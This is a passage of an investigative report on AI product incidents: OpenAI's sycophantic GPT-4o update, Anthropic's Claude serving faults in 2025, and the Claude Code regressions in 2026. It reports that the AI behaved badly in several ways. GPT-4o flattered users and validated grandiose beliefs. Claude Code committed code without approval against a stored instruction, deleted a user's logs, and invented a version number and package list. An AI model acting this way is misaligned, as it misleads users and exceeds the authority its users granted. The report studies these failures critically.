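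None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec told the model to avoid it. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as the way a model mirrors its user and the emotional reliance that can follow, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some AI experts were astounded by the gap, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law's brief links to two public sets of test questions, but those may not have caught this fault. Much of the published research concerns whether a model will change a factual answer to match the user's opinion, which is a narrower failing than overpraising a school essay.

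The A/B test gave the clearest signal in favour of release. OpenAI said the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the model's answers and were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

The last check was the "vibe check", in which some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other measurements looked good. In its second explanation, it called this "the wrong call" and said that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in those measurements. It promised, among other changes, to let problems of this kind block future launches.

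### Did the testers name the problem?

OpenAI and the Times differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too geared toward prolonging conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

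The reconstruction places the Slack channel before the decision to release but does not date it. If that order is right, OpenAI's statement is true only in a narrow sense, perhaps that testers were not required to check for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* interprets it roughly that way, saying that testers were told to focus on tone and style but were given no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The disagreement may also be partly about labels, since a manager could have treated a warning about over-the-top validation as a comment on style when the person giving it meant something more serious. The employees' account deserves more weight on this point, because three people gave it and OpenAI had a reason to play the warning down. But some of the Times's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the messages.

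Hill and Valentino-DeVries also give a motive. By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests record, but does not mention that HH brought people back more often. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the measure to the newspaper, saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return because a chatbot flatters them, and the measure counts both kinds of return.

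It is still unclear who made the final decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release, what score the update had needed to pass and how it had compared with earlier versions. OpenAI refers only to "we" in its accounts, and the reconstruction names Turley as the overseer but does not say that he overruled the testers.

The most relevant testing took place and produced a warning, so the failure came afterwards, when OpenAI weighed that warning against the user data. The update is therefore only weakly linked to the events Georgetown Law also lists from the year before the release, including the departure of many safety researchers and a report that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing.

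### Two explanations in four days

In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on "short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up. It did not mention the A/B test or the testers' doubts, so a reader could have concluded that the company had chosen a poor training target and that nobody could have seen the result in advance. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin", although he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a personality fault on its news site.

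The second explanation, published three days later, described the reward signals, the result of each check and the decision to release the update. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Nearly everything outsiders know about how the update was released comes from that document or from the Times's later reporting. Without the second explanation, the public would not have learned until November, if at all, that staff had raised doubts.

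Both explanations are incomplete in another respect. They present the fault as something that arrived with the April update and left with the rollback.

### The version that came back

Complaints about flattery started before 24 April. On 18 April an X user, Craig Weiss, wrote that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). Weiss was using the previous version, which OpenAI had released on 27 March. In Futurism, Al-Sibai described "weeks of user complaints" before Altman's Sunday post, and eWeek reported that the problem seemed to stem from the March update. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates".

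*ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's notice for the March version, which promised a "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" model with shorter and clearer answers. As early as October 2024, Jang had told the Financial Times that her team had tried to replace the chatbot's preachy manner with a cheerful one and found the result "maybe overly friendly". In March 2025 Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. It is unclear whether they arrived before or after the 27 March update, so they may have been a reaction to an earlier version.

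The rollback restored that March version, which staff called GG and which was one of the updates Altman had just called sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Journal also reported that the company returned to a March version, and that this version was still sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a different version, from November 2024, but the two newspapers agree and had sources inside the company. OpenAI told users only that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour, which was true by comparison with HH.

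The difference between the two versions matters for judging the harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper did not sort the cases by model version, but HH was live for less than a week, and the article describes people having such conversations throughout the spring and summer. For most of that time they were talking to the restored March model, which remained ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

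The delay therefore depends on which fault is measured. Users complained about the extreme flattery of the April update and Altman responded within about a day, but the rollback took until the fifth day. Complaints also linked a milder flattery to the March update. The earliest dated post about it came after 22 days and Altman's first admission after 29, and no rollback followed. OpenAI has not identified a cause in the March version, so by a strict definition the milder flattery is only a suspected regression. The extreme flattery may have helped to hide it, because the model that remained once HH was gone looked balanced by comparison.

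## Why did Claude's serving faults of 2025 take weeks to find?

The faults that Anthropic introduced into Claude's servers in August 2025 were hard to spot because most requests still got a normal answer, and many of the bad answers looked like mistakes that language models make anyway. With Grok and GPT-4o, a single screenshot was enough to show that something was wrong, and users caught those problems within hours or a day. The earliest Claude fault went live on 5 August. Anthropic began investigating in late August and first told the public about that fault on 8 September, 34 days after it started.

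All three faults were in the serving layer, which is unusually complicated at Anthropic. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own apps and API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic said in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) that it aims for the same quality on every platform, so engineers have to check each infrastructure change on all of them.

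### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model with a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

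Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suggested a possible reason by quoting documentation for YaRN, a method of stretching a model to handle longer texts. Common implementations apply the same stretching factor to texts of any length, which can hurt performance on short ones. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it used anything similar.

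### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable models.

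### A bug in choosing the next word

The compiler fault also began in late August. Claude assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. To avoid nonsense, it uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens, adding them until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the probabilities, which is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the likeliest tokens quickly but allows some errors among the least likely.

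The trouble dates to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, where a model should always choose that token. Rounding caused the error. Claude computes token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor natively uses 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into chip instructions, moves some calculations to 32 bits to save time.

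As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4125, which the 16-bit format stores as 0.4121. If one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability reaches it, the software discards the best candidate because 0.4121 is less than 0.4125.

By August 2025 engineers had traced the rounding problem to its source, and on 26 August they deployed a rewrite that fixed it and removed the workaround Anthropic had put in earlier. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests a machine handles together). The bug came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail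 on the next. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

### The delays

Each delay in the table runs from the day the fault went live. The corruption and compiler faults each have two rows because Anthropic repaired them at different times for different models.

| Fault and model | Live from | Fix | First public statement | Days to fix | Days to statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
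| Routing, Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 8 September | 30 | 34 |
| Corruption, Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | 29 August | 3 | 4 |
| Corruption, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 17 September | 8 | 23 |
| Compiler, Haiku 3.5 | 26 August | 4 September | 8 September | 9 | 13 |
| Compiler, Opus 3 | 26 August | 12 September | 12 September | 17 | 17 |

Anthropic's dates do not always agree. It dated the start of the compiler fault to 25 August in one part of the postmortem, but to 26 August in another part and on the status page. The discrepancy is bigger for the routing fault. Anthropic said in its 8 September notice that it had rolled out the fix and resolved the incident, but according to the postmortem the rollout was not complete on the company's own platform until 16 September, and on Bedrock until the 18th. Some customers may therefore have received misrouted answers for up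 to six weeks.

The Opus 4.1 repair was much faster than the others. Anthropic announced it at 17:02 UTC on 29 August, in a notice preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). The company blamed a rollout of the "inference stack", the software that runs the model, and warned of malformed responses and trouble with tools in Claude Code. Willison (2025) calculated in *30th August 2025* that the fault had lasted 56.5 hours. Its dates and affected models match those of the corruption fault almost exactly, so the two were very probably the same. If so, Anthropic had found and reversed the fault in one model and left it running in Sonnet 4 for another five days. The company has not explained that gap or said who noticed the Opus problem.

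How quickly users noticed is harder to establish. Anthropic said that some began reporting worse answers in early August, which would mean they caught the routing fault within days. But Anthropic did not publish the reports, and with 0.8% of requests affected, they may have been ordinary complaints. A Hacker News user who had relied for months on a tool that gave Claude the layout of a database recalled that in early August Claude stopped using it unless told to. The user posted this after Anthropic's notice appeared, so it cannot count as a first public report. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) collected complaints from Reddit, X and YouTube, mainly from late August onwards, when far more people were running into faults.

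### Why the complaints contradicted each other

The routing fault hit some customers repeatedly and missed most of the others because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-up messages too. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random across 1,000 conversations of 20 requests each, about 148 conversations would be affected, mostly with one bad answer each. If routing were perfectly sticky, the same 160 misrouted requests would make up the whole of eight conversations. Those eight users would complain that Claude had become useless, and nearly everyone who replied to them would truthfully say it was working fine.

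Real routing was somewhere between those extremes, and Anthropic has not published enough to say where. It said that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault was live had at least one message misrouted. Some Hacker News commenters found that reassuring, reasoning that one bad message is "basically nothing". Others replied that with sticky routing many of those people had probably had far more than one, and that Anthropic had left out the figures that would show how many.

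Exposure to the faults also varied by platform. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The corruption and compiler faults did not affect either service. A Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex had never noticed a problem. Customers could not see which kind of chip had answered them, so they could not sort their complaints by chip. One commenter proposed that Anthropic label the platforms A, B and C so that users could spot the pattern.

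Unrelated problems added to the confusion. In a LinkedIn post reported by InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, described capacity and reliability problems "throughout much of July and August". IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) records an ordinary outage of that model on 27 August, while the corruption fault was active. Anthropic also tightened the usage limits on Claude Code on 28 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025).

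Anthropic had also looked into complaints of this kind before and found nothing. In 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that he saw nowhere "where drift could happen". Later that year the company looked into complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported no widespread issue. Clinton's argument was sound for the weights, but the weights did not cause the 2025 faults. Still, having found nothing twice, Anthropic had some reason to expect the same a third time. On 30 August, Willison still thought that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

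Outsiders could not work out the cause of Claude's faults from its replies, as they had with Grok, whose near-identical replies led them to infer that someone had tampered with its instructions. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a Hacker News thread from 9 September, programmers made good guesses based on their knowledge of how such services work, but nobody outside Anthropic could test those guesses. One suspected speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the easy words and a large one checks them, and thought that Anthropic had made the check too lax. Another suspected floating-point arithmetic, which was fairly close to the compiler fault. A third wondered in passing whether queries had gone to the wrong model.

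### Why Anthropic's own checks stayed silent

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before it deploys a change. Engineers also try the change by hand, and it goes first to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the decline that users described. Anthropic attributed this to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a line with a stray character can run the program, see the error and correct it. It then passes a test that scores only the finished program, but the user has seen the mistake and waited for the repair.

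Anthropic also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A benchmark of 500 tasks on which a model normally scores 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points from chance alone. In early August the misrouting fault affected 0.8% of requests, so even if every misrouted request had failed outright, the score would have dropped by only about half a point, too little for such a benchmark to detect reliably.

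At 16%, the same calculation gives a drop of about eleven points, which would have been hard to overlook. Claude's ability to recover would have made the real drop smaller. The evaluations may also have missed the fault because they did not pass through the load balancer causing it. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests this explanation.

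Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noted an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known right answer, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was simply more evaluations. A unit test of the sampling code would have taken little work and, unlike a benchmark, would have given a clear pass or fail. But the compiler bug depended on the batch size and neighbouring operations, so a test run in isolation could easily have missed it. Hearn's criticism is stronger for the corruption fault, and Anthropic did add a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident.

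### Privacy rules

Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that customers have not sent in as feedback. An engineer who saw a Reddit post saying that Claude had ruined a project usually could not open the conversation. Customers could share a conversation by using the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps or typing "/bug" in Claude Code. Public complaints seem to have been far more numerous than useful reports of this kind, but they gave engineers little they could reproduce.

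Loosening the privacy rules would weaken protection for customers whose conversations contain medical questions or unreleased code. When Anthropic asked for more user reports, a Hacker News commenter was alarmed that pressing thumbs-down could mean giving up their privacy. Another replied that an on-screen message warns users that the entire conversation will go to the company.

Privacy rules probably do not account for most of the delay. Anthropic presumably needed only its own routing records to learn that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the wrong pool of servers, and software can count Thai characters in English answers without anyone reading them. Privacy rules better explain why engineers struggled to reproduce vague complaints than why no alarm went off when requests began going to the wrong servers.

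### The spike on 29 August

Engineers knew that complaints were rising online, but they had no clear way to match them with recent changes to the system. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The change was routine, and an engineer checking it for bugs would have found none, because it only exposed more traffic to an error that had been live for 24 days. Anthropic also announced that day that it had dealt with the fault in Opus 4.1, so staff may have attributed some of the new complaints to that fault.

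Users' reports helped once engineers had a specific fault in mind. Anthropic first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It then recognised the same bug in users' complaints about Opus 3 and reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model too as a precaution.

### Was Anthropic saving money?

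Many customers believed that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to cope with demand. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* suggested a link with the new usage limits and called on the company to publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. On 8 September Anthropic denied degrading quality intentionally, and in the postmortem it repeated that it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load.

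The postmortem gave dates, routing percentages by platform and code that reproduced the compiler bug, which Anthropic had shared with the XLA engineers. That much checkable detail answers a good part of the challenge and makes a cover story less likely. But the postmortem left out the share of requests affected by the corruption and compiler faults, as one Hacker News commenter complained, and no outsider has audited the details it did give.

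Customers who blamed cost-cutting were partly right about where the faults came from. Anthropic had written in its notice of 29 August that it often makes changes to improve the efficiency and throughput of its models, and commenters took this as an admission. Two of the faults did come from work to make Claude run faster, since approximate top-k was a speed shortcut and the corruption arose from a performance optimisation. But there is no good evidence that Anthropic meant the answers to get worse. It later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

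Complaints continued after the repairs. Around the day of the postmortem, vintagedave wrote in *Ask HN* that for the past couple of weeks Claude Code had misunderstood well-known programming libraries and had committed code without approval, despite a stored instruction never to do so. The routing fix had barely finished reaching all of Anthropic's own servers, so these problems may have been the last effects of a known fault. They may equally have been the normal unreliability of a coding agent, and nobody has established which.

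## How did users document the Claude Code regressions of 2026?

Claude Code saves a log of every session on the user's own computer, recording each file the agent read, each edit it made and each command it ran. When the agent got worse in the spring of 2026, customers could use these logs to measure what had changed, which nobody outside Anthropic could do during the serving faults of 2025. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed the best-known audit on 2 April. She correctly concluded that something was wrong with Claude Code, but she blamed a change that was probably harmless, and most of the decline she measured came before any of the faults that Anthropic later admitted.

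Those faults came from three separate changes to the harness.

| Change | Live from | Undone | Days live | Days from change to postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | 50 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | 28 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | 7 |

According to the postmortem Anthropic published on 23 April, the lower effort and the deleted reasoning overlapped for twelve days, and none of the three faults was live between 10 and 16 April. Each change affected different customers at different times, so the combined effect, as Anthropic put it, looked like broad and inconsistent degradation. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, and Cowork, another Anthropic product.

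### Lower effort by default

When Anthropic changed the default effort level, it told Max and Team subscribers in the release note that medium effort was now their default and called it "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (reproduced in NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Some people missed both the note and the dialog inside the program. One programmer told Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, that they learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that repairing the damage took perhaps a day.

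Anyone who wanted the model to think more could get that with one command. Anthropic tried to make this clearer with a notice at startup, an effort selector and the keyword "ultrathink", which raises the effort for a single turn, but most users stayed on medium effort.

Some customers may have waited longer than 34 days for high effort to return as the default. According to VentureBeat, the 7 April release note announced the change for API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise customers. It did not mention the individual Pro and Max plans, although the March note had announced a lower default for Max. According to the postmortem, all users now default to high effort or above, but it gives no separate date for Pro and Max subscribers.

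### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each step the model can see why it made its earlier edits. The harness sends this history to the API with every request. To reduce the cost, Anthropic caches text that its servers have already processed, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. When the user comes back, the servers have to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which the first message after an hour's break in a 900,000-token session would use up a significant part of the customer's usage limit.

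The change of 26 March was supposed to reduce that cost. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness would delete the old reasoning once, then go back to sending reasoning in full. A bug left the deletion on for the rest of the session. If a programmer returned from a long lunch and sent ten messages, Claude should have lost only the morning's reasoning. Instead, by the tenth message it could see only its latest block of reasoning and had lost its reasons for the earlier afternoon edits. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

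The deletions also kept causing cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reported their usage limits draining too fast. On the same day, 26 March, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at peak times, and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Customers whose allowance ran out quickly that week could therefore plausibly attribute it to the announced change.

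Willison estimated that he spent more time in idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, than in new ones. He had eleven idle sessions open when he read the postmortem and had closed dozens more a few days earlier.

### A cap on words

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model tends to write at length, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. One of the remedies was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running a command) and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A model that writes less between actions has less room to work things out or catch an error before the next one.

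This fault lasted four days, less than any of the others, and Anthropic found it with its own tests. But the company ran those tests only because customers' complaints had already led it to investigate. It removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a wider set of evaluations than it had used before the release, and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

InfoQ reported that, after the announced rollback, a Reddit user still found instructions in the system prompt telling the model to be brief. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic had removed, so the company may have kept its promise but left similar lines in place.

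### Laurenzo's audit

Laurenzo filed her complaint as an issue, a public bug report, on Claude Code's GitHub page. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full text of the audit, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The audit covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning from 30 January to 1 April. The team was using Claude Code for systems programming, including drivers for graphics chips. Claude wrote the report from the logs, and Vanik noted that Claude had also deleted his logs from January, when he thought it had worked as expected.

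The main finding is that the agent used to study code before changing it and later mostly just changed it.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March–1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
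| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break the surrounding code. According to the audit, the agent began inserting new code between a comment and the function it described, because it had not read the file.

The team had also written a script that blocked Claude from stopping whenever its message contained one of several dozen phrases, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the audit, had not fired before then.

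In early March Claude Code began to hide the text of Claude's reasoning, at first in 1.5% of blocks and by 12 March in all of them. Each block still carried a signature, a string of characters attached to the reasoning, and the audit used its length to estimate the length of the hidden text. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean that either length predicts the other exactly. The estimated median length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March and 600 from 12 March.

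These counts rule out the common theory, mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), that users were not seeing a decline but had grown used to something that once felt magical. Habit can change how people judge an agent's work, but not how many files the agent reads.

### Testing the audit

The audit's own estimates contradict its opening claim that the hiding of reasoning "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality. The reasoning had shrunk by two thirds before any of it was hidden, and its length barely changed afterwards, from 560 characters to 600. The estimates assume that Anthropic kept producing signatures in the same way after the hiding began, which outsiders can't check. If the estimates are sound, the hiding did not lower quality.

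Most of the decline also happened before the faults described in Anthropic's postmortem. File reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February and 2.0 in late March, so about 70% of the fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The caching bug was live only for the last week of the audit's data, and the word limit was introduced two weeks after the data ended. InfoQ concluded that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but given these dates, only the effort change could have affected most of the period. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quoted Laurenzo dating the decline to February.

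The team's workload also grew during those weeks, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. Counts that rose with the workload are therefore weak evidence of a regression. Rates, such as interruptions per thousand tool calls, are better evidence, but they can still shift when the agent moves to a different kind of task. The audit also has little data for the period it treats as normal. Judging by its percentages, the agent made only about 1,200 edits in those two weeks, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March.

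Even so, the larger workload can't explain the February drop, because the expansion came later, according to the audit. The work may have shifted from studying code to writing it, or Claude may have changed. Logs from a second team doing steadier work might have settled the question, but Claude Code deletes old session files after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting, so by April few people still had January logs to compare.

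Other parts of the audit are weaker:

- Someone added every phrase in the stop script after a particular incident, so the script was partly a list of things that Claude had recently done wrong. The audit does not say whether anyone ran it over the older logs, and without that, "never before" may only mean that the script did not exist. It also reacts to phrases such as "existing bug", which can be a truthful description.
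- The audit says that the team's API requests rose 80-fold from February to March while the number of prompts stayed level. It lists 5,608 prompts for February but only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of the February requests must be missing from the count.
- To show that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by load, the audit reports that the hourly figures differed by a factor of 8.8 after the hiding began and 2.6 before. The larger figure depends on 1 a.m., for which there were 13 samples. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the factor is 2.6 again.

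Some claims became less accurate as they spread. VentureBeat described a post on X that presented the audit's 67% figure as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. The audit had found a 67% drop in the estimated length of Claude's reasoning.

### Cherny's reply

Cherny answered on 6 April, on GitHub and then on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning was a "UI-only change", which affected what users saw but not how much Claude thought. The change saved time because the system no longer had to summarise the reasoning. He suspected that Claude, when it analysed the logs, had wrongly taken the missing text as a sign that it had thought less. That was a fair warning about the audit's headline, but it doesn't apply to the estimates from signature length, which didn't need the text.

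He named two other changes that he thought would have mattered. One was the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March, a day earlier than the postmortem did. The other was adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to think instead of giving it a fixed budget. Cherny said adaptive thinking tends to work better across the board. It is the only change either side named that fits the audit's timing, since the estimated reasoning length was still at its old level on 8 February.

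Users objected that they had already set effort to high and still got careless work. One of them shared five conversations through Claude Code's bug-report command. Within hours bcherny had read them and confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request had gone out at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He blamed adaptive thinking for giving too little reasoning to some turns, said the team was investigating, and suggested a setting that turns adaptive thinking off. The user who had shared the conversations tried the setting and soon reported similar failures. Another user said it made a huge difference.

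By then, Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's GitHub issue. A reader on Hacker News asked why the company had not posted the new finding on the issue, where people affected by the problem would look for it. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, and Anthropic has not said how its investigation of those five conversations ended.

Laurenzo's experience also counts against the effort change as the main cause. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, an anonymous blog post, quotes her saying that no combination of effort settings had changed the agent's preference for easy fixes. The February decline in her team's logs is therefore still a suspected regression. The audit correctly reported that Claude Code users were getting worse work in March, and Anthropic later confirmed two faults that at least partly overlapped the period it covered.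 The caching bug went live in the last week of the logs, when the interruption rate nearly doubled, though one team's figures can't prove a connection.

### A second set of logs

The GitHub user seanGSISG documented a change more clearly by analysing nearly 120,000 API calls from the Claude Code logs on two machines. The user reported that the cache lifetime had dropped from an hour back to five minutes in early March. With a shorter cache, people who pause often pay more often to process the same conversation again.

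Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had deliberately made this change on 6 March. He denied that it was a regression, explaining that storing text for an hour costs more at first and saves money only if the user returns to it often enough. Cherny added that the program could fall back to the five-minute cache for users who had turned off telemetry, the usage data it sends to Anthropic. On 14 April, according to its *Changelog*, Anthropic fixed that fallback for subscribers and gave API and cloud customers a setting for the one-hour cache.

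The cache complaint held up better than Laurenzo's because it was narrower. Cache lifetime is a setting that outsiders can check in the log, so they can date a change in it without deciding whether Claude had become less intelligent. Outsiders' test scores held up less well. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, posted that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one thirty. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had moved by about two points.

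Logs also help only people who read them. Reddit users complained that Claude Code hands more work than they expected to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this shows up only in the detailed logging mode. One commenter said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone watching the agent, but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

### What Anthropic told users in April

Anthropic fixed the caching bug on 10 April. The next day Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote on X that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. On 16 April Axios reported that Anthropic had responded to questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post on how to change the effort setting. That advice could not have helped anyone whose trouble came from the bug. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted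 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" for two weeks, a period that probably overlapped with the bug.

Shihipar and the staff who answered journalists may not have known about the repair, but they were telling customers that the problem lay in their settings while engineers were finding faults in the product. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers, in interviews or posts, accused the company of gaslighting them. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec and had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, was glad of the postmortem but thought a month was too long to wait. Unlike Vanik's analysis, his firm's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

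Many customers again suspected that Anthropic was saving money. The company denied it, as it had in 2025, but told Fortune that its infrastructure was stretched at peak hours. The postmortem describes the caching change as a way to cut token use in returning sessions. Using fewer tokens both saves Anthropic money and makes the customer's allowance last longer, so the motives are hard to separate. The bug undermined both goals, because every cache miss made the servers repeat work.

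### Why staff use and tests missed the faults

Anthropic knew from its own tests that lower effort had a cost, so only the other two faults slipped past its checks.

The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that opens a new session, runs a task and closes it would never trigger it. Staff were more likely to trigger it because they leave sessions open, but many were using a different build from the public one to try out new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, which ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, changed how the system queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version.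 Anthropic didn't say whether this was the same display change that Laurenzo blamed for the decline. After users reported the symptoms, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code to see whether it could have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the code from the other repositories involved, and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug went live, so the experiment shows what such a reviewer might catch in the future, not that anyone at Anthropic overlooked a tool that could have caught this bug at the time.

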